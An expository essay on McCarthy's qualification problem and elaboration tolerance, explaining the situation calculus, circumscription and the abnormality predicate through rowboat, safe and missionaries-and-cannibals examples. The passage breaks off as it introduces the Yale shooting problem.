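# The qualification problem and elaboration tolerance as early forms of open-world planning

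## The qualification problem and its background

The qualification problem, in artificial intelligence (AI) and the logic of action, is the problem of stating when an action will succeed, given that no one can list everything that might stop it. Rowing a boat across a river gets the passengers to the other side, unless the oars are missing, the hull leaks, or something else is wrong. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of AI, named the problem in the 1970s and was still writing about it in 2006.

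McCarthy later added a second idea, elaboration tolerance, which is the degree to which a formal theory can conveniently accommodate changes to a problem's description, ideally just by adding sentences. Both ideas concern an agent whose description of the world leaves out something that matters. Researchers now study much the same problem under the name open-world planning, which is planning with a model that may lack relevant facts, objects or rules. McCarthy came to it through a plan for a program that would act by reasoning in logic.

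### A program that acts by deduction

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which he had presented in November 1958 at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The program would store its knowledge as a list of sentences in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be statements, which it could use in further reasoning. Others would be commands, which the program would carry out before reasoning again from the changed circumstances. People could improve its behavior by telling it another fact, without rewriting its code.

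His example was a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), where "at" relates a place to a larger place that contains it. After about two dozen steps, the argument reaches do(go(desk, car, walking)), an instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked this example at the symposium, in an exchange recorded in *Discussion of the Paper*. He said the conclusion could not possibly follow from the premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel the flight. The premises also left out the departure time, the distance to the airport and the speed of the car. A sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex, and Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could pick out the facts that bear on a given problem from all the facts in the universe.

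McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a model for studying a kind of reasoning, not as a practical travel problem. The logic was to be faultless, although no one could guarantee the premises. He said that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, and that solving them there would make it easy to increase the complexity. The first claim has held up well, since an example with a rowboat is enough to produce the qualification problem. The second is a separate and uncertain prediction, and Bar-Hillel's objection was directed at it.

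### Situations, actions and fluents

A fuller answer to Bar-Hillel came a decade later, when McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out the situation calculus in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. The situation calculus is a logical language in which actions lead from one situation to another. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. No one can describe a situation in full, so a theory contains only some facts about it. A fluent is a fact or quantity whose value can change from one situation to the next, such as the time or whether it is raining in a certain place. Formally, a fluent is a function of situations. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The function result(p, a, s) gives the situation that follows when person p performs action a in situation s.

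McCarthy and Hayes gave a rule for opening a safe with a key. With the symbols slightly renamed and reordered, it reads:

at(p, x, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, x) → open(x, result(p, openWith(k, x), s))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". If person p is at safe x and has key k, and the key fits the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with that key. The three conditions to the left of the arrow are preconditions, which must hold for the action to succeed.

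Suppose that Ann stands at the safe in situation S0 with key K in her hand, and that K fits. The theory then contains at(Ann, Safe, S0), has(Ann, K, S0) and fits(K, Safe). These match the rule's three preconditions, so deduction yields open(Safe, S1), where S1 is short for result(Ann, openWith(K, Safe), S0). A program whose goal is an open safe has now proved, before acting, that one action will achieve it. In longer plans, S1 becomes the starting point for the next action. For example, a rule for taking papers out of the safe would have open(Safe, S1) among its preconditions.

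Even this small domain had to be expanded. Anyone who dials the right combination can open a safe, but a person who does not know the combination cannot carry out that plan. McCarthy and Hayes therefore introduced a term for a person's idea of the combination. To prove that the safe would open, they had to add the premise that this idea matches the real combination, a condition that the rule for keys does not suggest.

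Two other problems of this formalism are easy to confuse with the qualification problem. One is the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate rule for each unchanged fact. Ann still has her key in S1, but the axioms do not imply this because the rule describes only the safe. McCarthy and Hayes encountered the problem while formalizing a telephone call, when they could not prove that a person who looks up a number still has a telephone afterwards. They noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn statements about what stays unchanged. With 20 actions and 100 fluents, that would be 2,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial.

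The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. If Ann wheels the safe into the next room, the papers inside go with it, although a rule for moving safes would naturally mention only the safe. McCarthy (2000) notes in *Concepts of Logical AI* that events often have effects beyond those we are immediately inclined to write into the axioms for that kind of event.

In both problems, we assume that the action worked. But Ann's key may fit and the door still not open because the hinges have rusted solid. The rule for safes covers every person, key and situation, so one such case makes it false.

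### Conditions that no one can finish listing

The 1969 paper already describes the difficulty, though not under its later name. McCarthy and Hayes had assumed that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book will know it, and that dialing it will start a conversation. They then listed seven ways this could fail. The page may be missing from the book, the caller may be blind, or someone may have inked out the entry. The telephone company may have printed the wrong number, or the other person may have got a telephone too recently to be listed. The system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly fall ill. A clause could be added to the rule for each of these, but it is always possible to think of more, so excluding them one by one is impractical.

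Their provisional remedy was to weaken the rule so that dialing the number would *normally* lead to a conversation. The program could then conclude that dialing would *probably* lead to one, provided that this conclusion was consistent with everything else on its list. If the list included a sentence stating that the telephone system had broken down and a rule that no one can talk over a broken system, the program could not draw the conclusion. They pointed out that no general procedure can carry out the consistency check, and warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless. They were more confident that the problem itself was important for AI and needed some formalism.

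McCarthy's lecture *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) starts from a simple rule about boats. If a boat is at one point on a shore, things enter it, someone propels it to another point, and the things get out, then they will be at the second point. McCarthy called this rule "too rigid to be true", since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Amending the rule helps only until a critic demands another clause, which is always possible. McCarthy's deliberately silly example was the condition that no passing hawk drop a cow turd squarely onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. No one writing a rule for boats would have thought of this condition, but once someone mentions it, everyone can see that it belongs on the list.

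The best-known statement of the qualification problem followed in 1980, in McCarthy's *Circumscription*. He recalled that the problem "immediately arose" when he tried to express general common sense knowledge for the program he had proposed two decades earlier. His example is a rowboat, which one can use only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and fit each other. One can keep adding qualifications until the rules for using a rowboat are almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of a requirement they omit.

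That passage contains two complaints, and resolving one would not resolve the other. The first is that the list of conditions has no end. However long the rule grows, there is still some case in which every listed condition holds and the boat does not get across, so the rule is never strictly true. The second is that a long rule is hard to apply. McCarthy did not spell out why, but the reason is how deduction works. A reasoner cannot use a rule of the form "if A and B and C, then the boat crosses" to conclude that the boat crosses until it has established A, B and C. Once the rule requires sound rowlocks, someone has to inspect the rowlocks or already have a fact about them on record. Checking three conditions is easy, as with Ann's safe, but checking three hundred would take a careful traveler all day.

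A complete list would remove the first complaint but make the second worse, because the traveler would have the longest possible list to check. Sensors that could check every listed item instantly would make the rule easy to apply, but the hawk could still put the boat out of action if it was not on the list. So a short rule is false, a long one is useless in practice, and any rule in between has at least one of these faults.

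People manage without either kind of rule. They get in the boat expecting it to work, and they think about rowlocks only if something draws attention to them. McCarthy's 2000 description of the qualification problem centered on this difference between conditions people state and conditions they leave unsaid. A rule can easily state that an airline passenger needs a ticket. The passenger must also be wearing clothes, but that condition needs to stay implicit unless it somehow comes up.

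McCarthy wanted a way to assert that a boat can be used to cross water unless something prevents it, without specifying in advance what that might be. The reasoner would still need grounds for supposing that nothing does prevent it. For this step he proposed circumscription, a rule for conjecturing that a property holds of as few things as the known facts allow. In the 1977 lecture he also suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, since a fact persists unless something changes it, much as an action works unless something prevents it. He added that the reduction was still incomplete.

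### Missionaries, cannibals and a rowboat

McCarthy's standard test case was an old puzzle already used heavily in AI research. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. The task is to get all six across safely.

The computer scientist Saul Amarel had compared several ways of representing the puzzle. McCarthy's section on it, *Missionaries and Cannibals*, in the 1980 paper takes up the most economical of these. A state is three numbers: the missionaries, the cannibals and the boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. The first two numbers run from 0 to 3 and the last is 0 or 1, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible states. In twelve of them the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on one bank or the other, so a solver has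 only twenty to consider. One solution takes eleven crossings:

| Crossing | Who is in the boat | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (over) | one missionary, one cannibal | 220 |
| 2 (back) | one missionary | 321 |
| 3 (over) | two cannibals | 300 |
| 4 (back) | one cannibal | 311 |
| 5 (over) | two missionaries | 110 |
| 6 (back) | one missionary, one cannibal | 221 |
| 7 (over) | two missionaries | 020 |
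| 8 (back) | one cannibal | 031 |
| 9 (over) | two cannibals | 010 |
| 10 (back) | one cannibal | 021 |
| 11 (over) | two cannibals | 000 |

This search is trivial for a computer. McCarthy asked instead what justifies going from the English text to the three numbers, a step Amarel had taken himself before any program ran. The step does not follow by deduction, even when the English is translated into logic. One reason is that the text leaves out ordinary knowledge about boats, such as the fact that rowing across a river does not change the number of missionaries. A patient enough author could add this knowledge.

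McCarthy explained the other, deeper reason through an imaginary solver who refuses to take the puzzle as intended. The solver proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When the person posing the puzzle forbids bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the official answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak, have no oars, or be swallowed by a sea monster. The bridge and the helicopter are extra means of crossing, while the leak, the missing oars and the monster are qualifications in the strict sense, since each would stop the intended action from working.

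McCarthy thought it would be cheating to forbid all of this in the text of the puzzle. People do not need the extra wording, and the only version without loopholes might amount to Amarel's three numbers written out in English. Readers of puzzles rely on a convention that nothing exists or goes wrong beyond what the text and common knowledge imply. Someone sitting by a real river when six such people walked up would rely on that convention less. McCarthy wrote that the absence of a bridge would then be a hypothesis, which a sensible person might check by looking for one.

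### Bounded and common sense informatic situations

In later papers McCarthy drew a similar but more general distinction. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) defines an informatic situation as the kinds of information and the methods of reasoning available to an animal, a person or a program. In a bounded informatic situation, a person has decided in advance which phenomena to take into account. In much of celestial mechanics, for example, astronomers compute orbits from Newtonian gravitation and ignore the gas that escapes from a comet or the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. If those effects matter, they make a new theory.

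His standard example from AI was the blocks world, a toy domain in which a program stacks blocks on a table. The domain's language fully specifies a block's position by naming either its location or the block beneath it, so it cannot describe a block that lies partly on another. This limitation is harmless as long as the program never puts a block in such a position.

Mycin, an expert system that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, had a limited vocabulary that could lead to harm. It had terms for diseases, symptoms and drugs, but none for doctors or events in time, and none for patients because it assumed there was only one. A doctor therefore could not tell Mycin that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of cholera, for which Mycin would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, although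 the patient would die long before the course was over. Like the use of the rowboat, this treatment has a qualification, which Mycin's designers never wrote down: the patient must live long enough to finish it. McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind.

When a bounded system turns out to omit something important, its designers rebuild it from outside. McCarthy observed that no one does this for people, so they have to take new phenomena into account themselves. They live in the common sense informatic situation, in which any fact may turn out to be relevant. In one of his examples, a mother buying dinner remembers that her son, who likes steak, is flying in that afternoon. She decides to check whether the plane is on time, so knowledge about airlines and telephone numbers becomes relevant to a trip to the butcher.

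The barometer problem, which McCarthy discussed in 2000, shows that the possible solutions to a problem are open-ended too. An examiner asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer and expects the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But one could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. These alternatives rely on the barometer's weight, its shadow and its value to the janitor rather than its ability to measure pressure, and the list has no obvious end.

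Scientists can go wrong in the same way. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's rate of cooling that it was 20 to 40 million years old. According to McCarthy, Kelvin calculated correctly but got the wrong answer because he assumed that the only sources of heat were those he could infer from the science of his day. He did not account for heat from radioactivity, which was still unknown.

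McCarthy accepted that bounded theories can be useful. Real blocks on a real table are not perfect cubes, but the simple blocks-world theory may still be a good way to plan a tower. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, however, he objected to redefining the field in ways that left part of the work to people and so limited it to a bounded informatic situation. He held that a machine with human-level ability would have to decide for itself what information is relevant. He argued this mainly from what people can evidently do, and had no working program at the time to demonstrate it.

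Planning researchers draw a similar line between closed and open worlds. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it from its facts. If the timetable shows no noon train, the program concludes that there is none. This assumes that the program's facts are complete, much as Mycin's designers assumed that only diseases, symptoms and drugs mattered. In an open world, the agent's model may lack a fact, an object or a rule that the task depends on, and the agent has no list of what is missing.

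## How circumscription assumes that nothing unlisted is wrong

A traveler who finds a rowboat on the bank expects to cross in it, but drops that expectation on noticing a hole in the hull. Ordinary deductive logic cannot reproduce this change of mind because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy explained why it is monotonic in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a section of his 1980 paper on circumscription. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences. The list is still a proof of the same conclusion after more premises are added.

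He gave a parallel argument about models. A model of a set of sentences is a way the world could be in which they are all true. Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every model of the premises. Adding a premise can only rule out models, so a conclusion true in all the original models is true in all those that remain.

In ordinary logic, if a program's facts prove that the boat will get across, they still prove it after someone adds that the hull has a hole. If the program also has a rule that boats with holes never get across, its facts now contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Adding more axioms or another ordinary rule of inference cannot fix this, because the reasoning would still be monotonic. McCarthy needed nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

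In *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, Doyle (1985) contrasted this task with the easier one of discarding options that the available information already rules out, which many AI search methods do to save effort. But a hole in the hull is compatible with everything the traveler knew on first seeing the boat. To set off at all, the traveler has to ignore a real possibility, and so needs some principle for choosing which possibilities to ignore.

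### Conventions in puzzles, conjectures in life

The solver who proposed a bridge, a helicopter and a sea monster exploited the same gap, since ordinary logic rules out none of them. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy considered adding the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak." The addition is consistent with the puzzle, but anyone who makes it can no longer justify Amarel's three numbers. A further sentence must therefore be able to undo the inference from the text to the numbers.

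McCarthy used circumscription to minimize the obstacles to using the boat, and he counted a lack of oars as an obstacle. If the facts do not require any obstacle to exist, circumscription yields the conjecture that there is none, so the boat is usable. Assuming instead that nothing exists beyond what the text mentions would rule out the bridge and the helicopter, but McCarthy saw that it would also rule out the oars, since the text does not mention them either.

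How far to trust this conjecture depends on where the facts came from. McCarthy described circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life. By convention, if a puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, there is none. A draft of *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985) illustrates such conventions with a bird cage. A customer who orders a cage and gets one without a top can refuse to pay, even if no one said that the bird could fly. A customer whose bird is a penguin should say so when ordering. If most customers kept penguins, the convention would still be sound but would be inefficient.

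A description of a real river crossing may not list everything that is wrong. A program that has assumed that the boat is sound might carry out its plan at once or, more cautiously, first look for facts that would change the plan. McCarthy allowed for both, and circumscription does not determine which to choose.

### The schema and its minimal models

The 1980 version works on a single predicate, which is a property or relation that the language can express. Let A(P) be a sentence that combines all the facts under consideration, where P is the predicate to minimize. Let A(Φ) be the same sentence with Φ in place of P. In slightly modernized notation, the circumscription of P is:

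[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and Φ (phi) stands for any condition expressible in the language. A(Φ) means that Φ meets every requirement the facts place on P. The next part means that everything satisfying Φ also satisfies P, and the conclusion is that everything satisfying P also satisfies Φ. This means that no condition that fits the facts can cover only some of the things P covers, so P is as small as it can be.

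McCarthy's simplest example has three facts: a is a block, b is a block, and c is a block. If Φ(x) is the condition "x is a, b or c", it meets the three requirements, and the facts guarantee that everything satisfying it is a block. The schema then gives the new conclusion that every block is a, b or c. If someone adds that d is a block, the condition no longer fits the facts, and the reasoner loses that conclusion.

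The formula is called a schema because it is a template, with one sentence for each choice of Φ. Second-order logic can replace the template with a single sentence, since it allows "for every" to range over properties as well as objects:

A(P) ∧ ∀Φ[(A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))]

The idea is the same, but this version is stronger because it also covers properties that no expression in the language describes.

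Circumscription is easier to picture in terms of models. Two models of the facts can contain the same objects and differ only in which objects satisfy P. One is smaller than the other if the objects that satisfy P in it are only some of those that satisfy P in the other. A model is minimal if no smaller one exists. McCarthy proved that every instance of the schema is true in all minimal models, so anything a reasoner concludes by using it is also true in all of them.

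There may be several minimal models. If the only fact is that a or b is a block, then a is the only block in one minimal model and b is the only block in another. As Doyle emphasized, circumscription makes a predicate minimal but not necessarily unique. Minimization can also lead to unwarranted conclusions. If a notice on the dock warns that the hull leaks or an oar is broken, minimizing the faults implies that the boat has exactly one of them, although the notice allows for both and a neglected boat could easily have both.

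### A boat with nothing wrong

McCarthy came to favor one general-purpose predicate, Ab, short for "abnormal". Ab(x) means that something is out of the ordinary about x. With the symbol ¬ for "not", and leaving situations out for brevity, a small theory of boats needs only two sentences:

boat(B)

∀x(boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → crosses(x))

The premises are that B is a boat and that any boat that is not abnormal gets its passengers across. The second premise, the boat rule, rules out nothing by itself, because one can keep it true by counting every boat that fails as abnormal. McCarthy acknowledged that such a rule seems to assert only that a tool works unless it doesn't, but he thought it was still useful because it suggests making a plan that uses the tool. To get a prediction from the rule, the reasoner must also assume that Ab, the predicate for abnormality, holds of as little as possible.

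Consider a world in which the boat is the only object. The theory then has three models:

| Is B abnormal? | Does B cross? | Minimal if "crosses" is fixed? | Minimal if "crosses" can vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |

The 1980 definition compares two models only if they agree on everything except Ab, so they must agree on whether the boat crosses. Any boat that fails to cross has to be abnormal, so the last model is never compared with one in which B is normal, and it counts as minimal. The reasoner learns that B is abnormal exactly if it fails to cross, but not whether it will cross.

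The schema fails at the same point. To show that nothing is abnormal, the reasoner would choose a Φ that holds of nothing. But A(Φ) then requires every boat to cross, which is what the reasoner was trying to prove.

In 1980, McCarthy got around this by circumscribing only some of the facts. His example was moving block A onto block C. He circumscribed the sentences that listed possible obstacles (one of the two is not a block, one of them is not clear, or A is too heavy) and left out the sentence connecting obstacles to the outcome. It followed that nothing prevents the move if both are blocks, both are clear and A is not too heavy. The program still had to establish each of these conditions, either by finding it among its facts or by conjecturing it through further circumscription. For instance, if the only recorded fact about stacking was that A is on B, the program could conjecture that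 nothing is on A or C. This works, but the program again has a list of conditions to check, though the list is now finite.

The better solution was to let "crosses" vary while minimizing Ab. The reasoner can then compare models that disagree about whether the boat crosses, and only the first model in the table is minimal. In the published version of *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1986) called the new method formula circumscription. It can minimize any formula, not just a single predicate, and it specifies which predicates may vary. The other predicates are parameters, which stay fixed, much as some quantities do in a minimization problem in calculus. For the boat, with Ab and "crosses" as the variables, the definition becomes:

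A(Ab, crosses) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀crosses′ [(A(Ab′, crosses′) ∧ ∀z(Ab′(z) → Ab(z))) → ∀z(Ab′(z) ↔ Ab(z))]

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and Ab′ and crosses′ are trial versions of the predicates Ab and crosses. The formula means that no Ab′ can fit the facts and cover fewer things than Ab does, even if crosses′ replaces crosses.

To use the formula, the reasoner has to find suitable trial versions. In his 1984 draft of the paper, McCarthy recommends "wishful thinking" for this step in a similar example about birds. Here the wish is that every boat crosses and nothing is abnormal, so crosses′ holds of exactly the boats and Ab′ holds of nothing. Both sentences of the theory are true of these trial versions, and Ab′ covers no more than Ab because it holds of nothing. The formula then implies that Ab′ and Ab coincide, so Ab is empty. B is therefore not abnormal, and by the boat rule it crosses.

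Now add a leak:

leaks(B)

∀x(leaks(x) → Ab(x))

Ab′ can no longer be empty, because B leaks and leaky boats are abnormal. B is abnormal in every model, so the boat rule does not apply to it, and the theory no longer implies that B crosses. This required no change to the boat rule. The theory also does not imply that B will fail to cross, since some leaky boats do make it. That conclusion would need a further rule, for example that leaky boats normally sink.

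### Choosing what may vary

Suppose instead that the theory includes the rule about leaks from the start, but no one has reported a leak. If "leaks" is a parameter, the reasoner can compare only models that agree on which boats leak. A model in which B leaks then remains minimal, so the reasoner can conclude only that B crosses if it does not leak. The reasoner can conclude that B crosses only if "leaks" can vary too. Every other known cause of trouble must also be able to vary, unless the facts already determine whether it is present.

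The list of variables is kept outside the theory. McCarthy suggested putting it in a separate "policy" database that states what to minimize and what may vary. He called this "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory" and noted that new kinds of things would be awkward to add, because the policy would have to mention them. So a new way for boats to fail may require editing the policy as well as adding a sentence, although the method was meant to avoid such edits.

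Letting more predicates vary can also have strange results. McCarthy's bird example starts from a rule that things in general do not fly. Every bird is an exception to this rule, so it counts as abnormal in one respect. If the predicate "bird" may vary, along with those for ostriches, penguins and canaries, minimizing abnormality leads to the conclusion that there are no birds. The problem disappears for individuals that the facts mention. Given a canary called Tweety and an ostrich called Joe, circumscription correctly concludes that Tweety flies and Joe does not. Choosing what may vary takes more care when facts change over time, as the Yale shooting problem later showed.

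The full theory also has to keep an object that is abnormal in one way from counting as abnormal in every way. A boat with peeling paint is out of the ordinary, but the paint does not affect whether it can cross a river. McCarthy therefore applied Ab to aspects of things and gave each default rule its own aspect. Peeling paint then makes a boat abnormal in an aspect unrelated to crossing. He described these aspects as abstract entities and considered their unintuitiveness "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

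When two rules conflict, someone may also have to decide which exception to prefer. McCarthy sketched a variant called prioritized circumscription, which minimizes some kinds of abnormality before others. He hoped it would be the most natural and powerful version, but had not yet worked out how a program could deduce the priorities from ordinary sentences in its theory.

### Obstacles as things

McCarthy's 1980 version had its own abstract entities, the "somethings" that might prevent the use of a boat. He described the need for them as a drawback of his method. In his notation, prevents(z, a, s) means that obstacle z prevents action a from working in situation s. Obstacles such as leakiness or a lack of oars are thus objects that can be named, counted and compared in the language.

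Philosophers and scientists might be reluctant to accept such things, McCarthy acknowledged, but people talk about "something wrong with the boat" all the time. He challenged anyone who wanted to avoid them to express this sentence in a formal language: "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat." With obstacles as things, it is easy:

prevents(Leakiness, row(B), s) ∧ ∃z(prevents(z, row(B), s) ∧ z ≠ Leakiness)

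The symbol ∃z means "there is a z". A language that has only separate predicates for particular faults cannot quantify over faults in this way. We can use it to state that the boat leaks and also has another named fault, such as missing oars or a broken rowlock, but this leaves out any fault for which the language has no word. This seems to me a strong argument for McCarthy's choice, since anyone who knows that a boat has failed, but not why, needs a way to represent that knowledge.

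However, the way obstacles are counted affects which models are minimal. A boat missing both oars could be said to have one obstacle or two, and no fact about the boat determines which. McCarthy noted more generally that the results of circumscription depend on the predicates used to express the facts, and he compared choosing them to choosing a coordinate system in physics. The analogy is imperfect because changing predicates can alter what a reasoner conjectures about the world, while changing coordinates doesn't affect physical predictions.

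### What one predicate can and cannot do

The abnormality predicate partly answers both complaints behind the qualification problem. The boat rule stays true when some unlisted condition stops a boat, because Ab covers causes that no one has thought of. If a critic brings up the hawk that disables a diesel boat, the author can add a sentence stating that such a boat is abnormal. The rule is also easy to apply, because circumscription lets a reasoner assume that the rowlocks are sound without first proving it.

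Circumscription gives much less help once something has gone wrong. Suppose the traveler rows out and the boat fails to cross. The boat rule then implies that B is abnormal, but does not identify the fault. Since Ab(B) must now hold, a model in which the boat leaks and one in which it does not are equally minimal, because each has one abnormal boat. The theory contains no information about which faults are common or how to test for them. A person would look for water in the hull, but a program would need further knowledge about symptoms and inspections to do the same.

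Circumscription also treats all ignorance alike. Doyle described its underlying assumption as the belief that if something were wrong, we would know about it. This is reasonable in some cases, such as the 1985 draft's example of a person who reasons, "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it." It is much less reasonable for a crack below the waterline that no one has looked for. Yet a theory with no sentence about cracks yields the same conjecture whether someone has just inspected the hull or has never seen the boat. Someone writing the theory could add a rule that an uninspected hull is abnormal, but would first have to think of hulls as something to inspect.

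McCarthy wrote that the conjecture is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A program with a large database would have to select facts for each problem, and if it overlooked a recorded leak, it would assume that the boat was sound. Circumscription starts after that selection, so it does not answer Bar-Hillel's objection of 1958. McCarthy did point out that irrelevant facts do no logical harm, so a program can safely include too many, although it then has more to reason about.

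### Formal limits

The table of boat models showed that the 1980 version could not prove that the boat would cross. David Etherington, Robert Mercer and Raymond Reiter showed in 1985 that this limitation is general, and that predicate circumscription cannot account for the standard kinds of default reasoning. If a statement does not mention Ab and does not follow from the facts, it is false in at least one model. Shrinking Ab in that model until it is minimal, while keeping everything else the same, leaves the statement false. The statement is therefore false in a minimal model, so circumscription cannot yield it. The argument assumes that every model can be shrunk to a minimal one, which is true of most everyday theories. Formula circumscription avoids this limitation because it lets other predicates change while Ab shrinks.

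Circumscription has a related problem with identity. Suppose that rowing takes two oars and the facts mention Oar1 and Oar2. Both names might refer to the same oar. People normally assume that different names refer to different things, but circumscription cannot supply this assumption directly, because it compares two models only if each name refers to the same object in both. McCarthy credited Reiter and Etherington with pointing out that minimizing equality does not work. He instead treated the names themselves as the objects of the theory and used circumscription to minimize a predicate that holds of two names if they denote the same thing. He found the result awkward, and the other examples in his paper would have needed revision to fit it.

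Some theories have no minimal model. Suppose the days are numbered from 1 without end, the boat is out of order on some day, and whenever it is out of order on one day it is also out of order on the next. If the boat is first out of order on day 5, there is a smaller model in which day 5 is fine and the boat is first out of order on day 6. Starting on day 7 gives a smaller model still, and so on forever, so every model has a smaller one. The second-order version of circumscription requires a minimal model, so it turns these consistent facts into a contradiction.

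Researchers had proposed a restricted form of circumscription that never causes such contradictions. But *The importance of open and recursive circumscription* (Besnard, Mercer and Moinard, 1989) showed that this form is too weak, because it misses conclusions in some crucial theories for which the standard version works properly. These contradictions cannot arise in a world with finitely many objects, where a predicate can shrink only so many times. They are therefore less of a concern for a theory about one boat and six passengers than for one about unlimited time.

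Computation is a more practical obstacle, even when every fact is a simple true-or-false statement. With n such statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, or more than a million for n = 20. An ordinary deduction is refuted by any combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and checking a proposed combination is quick. To refute a conclusion drawn by circumscription, the combination must also be minimal, and checking this can mean searching through all the smaller ones.

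Eiter and Gottlob (1993) proved in *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are Π^P_2-Complete* that this second search is unavoidable in general, in the sense that the problem is among the hardest at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many layers of search they involve, and ordinary deduction of this kind is at the first level. McCarthy had wanted to spare a reasoner from checking an endless list of conditions, but unless the two levels are the same, which most computer scientists doubt, proving that a conjecture follows by circumscription is harder in the worst case than ordinary deduction.

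Many theories are much easier to reason with than the worst case. In *The Complexity of Closed World Reasoning and Circumscription*, Cadoli and Lenzerini identified which restricted kinds of theory are tractable. The boat theory is easy because its rules about abnormality contain no either-or conclusions. A program can start from the known facts, apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and treat everything else as normal.

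Variables and functions can make theories harder again. Circumscribing two axioms about natural numbers (that 0 is a number, and that the successor of every number is a number) produces the principle of mathematical induction. The second-order form of this result is not equivalent to any first-order sentence, and most theorem provers of the time used first-order logic. McCarthy reported in the 1984 draft that no reasoning or problem-solving program yet used circumscription. He demonstrated it with EKL, an interactive theorem prover that could handle second-order logic. EKL verified a complete proof that the birds that fly are exactly the non-ostriches, but a person had to supply each step. The exercise also exposed errors in his axioms.

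### Default logic and the closed-world assumption

Circumscription is close to the closed-world assumption, but the two differ when the facts include an "or". Given the notice about a leak or a broken oar, a program using the closed-world assumption cannot derive either fault, so it concludes that neither is present, which contradicts the notice. Circumscription concludes that one of them is present. For rules without such either-or conclusions about the predicate being minimized, Reiter (1982) proved in *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)* that circumscription turns the listed sufficient conditions into necessary ones. If the only rules about abnormal boats are that leaky boats and boats without oars are abnormal, then a boat is abnormal only if it leaks or lacks oars. Ab can cover unnamed causes, but after circumscription the reasoner assumes none of them is present.

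Reiter's default logic uses rules such as "if x is a boat, and it is consistent to assume that x crosses, conclude that x crosses." In simple cases it gives the same answers as circumscription. McCarthy saw two advantages in circumscription. First, a default that blocks are not on one another lets a program conclude, for each named block, that it is not on block A, while circumscription also yields the general conclusion that no block is on A. Second, a program using default logic has to check that its assumptions are consistent, which requires reasoning about the theory from outside, while circumscription stays within the logic. However, finding suitable trial predicates for circumscription can be just as difficult as checking consistency, which reduces the second advantage.

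The two methods also handle conflicts differently. In one of Reiter's examples, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Default logic allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Circumscription yields only what the two sets share, which is that Nixon is an exception to one rule or the other. A cautious reasoner may prefer that answer, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on whether Nixon is a pacifist.

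McCarthy also described a case that circumscription might not handle well. A person is hurrying to catch a train at a station across the tracks. If a train might be coming, the safe choice is to take the bridge, because assuming that there is no train could be fatal. But a person who assumed that a train was coming would think it was too late to catch it and give up. The right decision depends on the mere possibility of a train, and McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription does not deal with possibility directly.

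## Default assumptions about actions and their wrong answers

A traveler who decides to take a boat makes a default assumption about a single moment, but a plan with several steps requires many assumptions. Someone who loads a boat, waits for the wind to drop and then rows across assumes that the rowing will work, and that the cargo will stay aboard and the hull will stay sound in the meantime. In his 1986 paper on applying circumscription, McCarthy used the abnormality predicate for these assumptions of persistence too. A fact would remain true after an action unless that combination of fact, action and situation was abnormal. Circumscription would minimize these abnormalities, so one method would handle both the frame problem and the qualification problem.

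Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, computer scientists at Yale University, tried this method on a three-action story now famous as the Yale shooting problem. The answer was much weaker than expected.

### Load, wait, shoot

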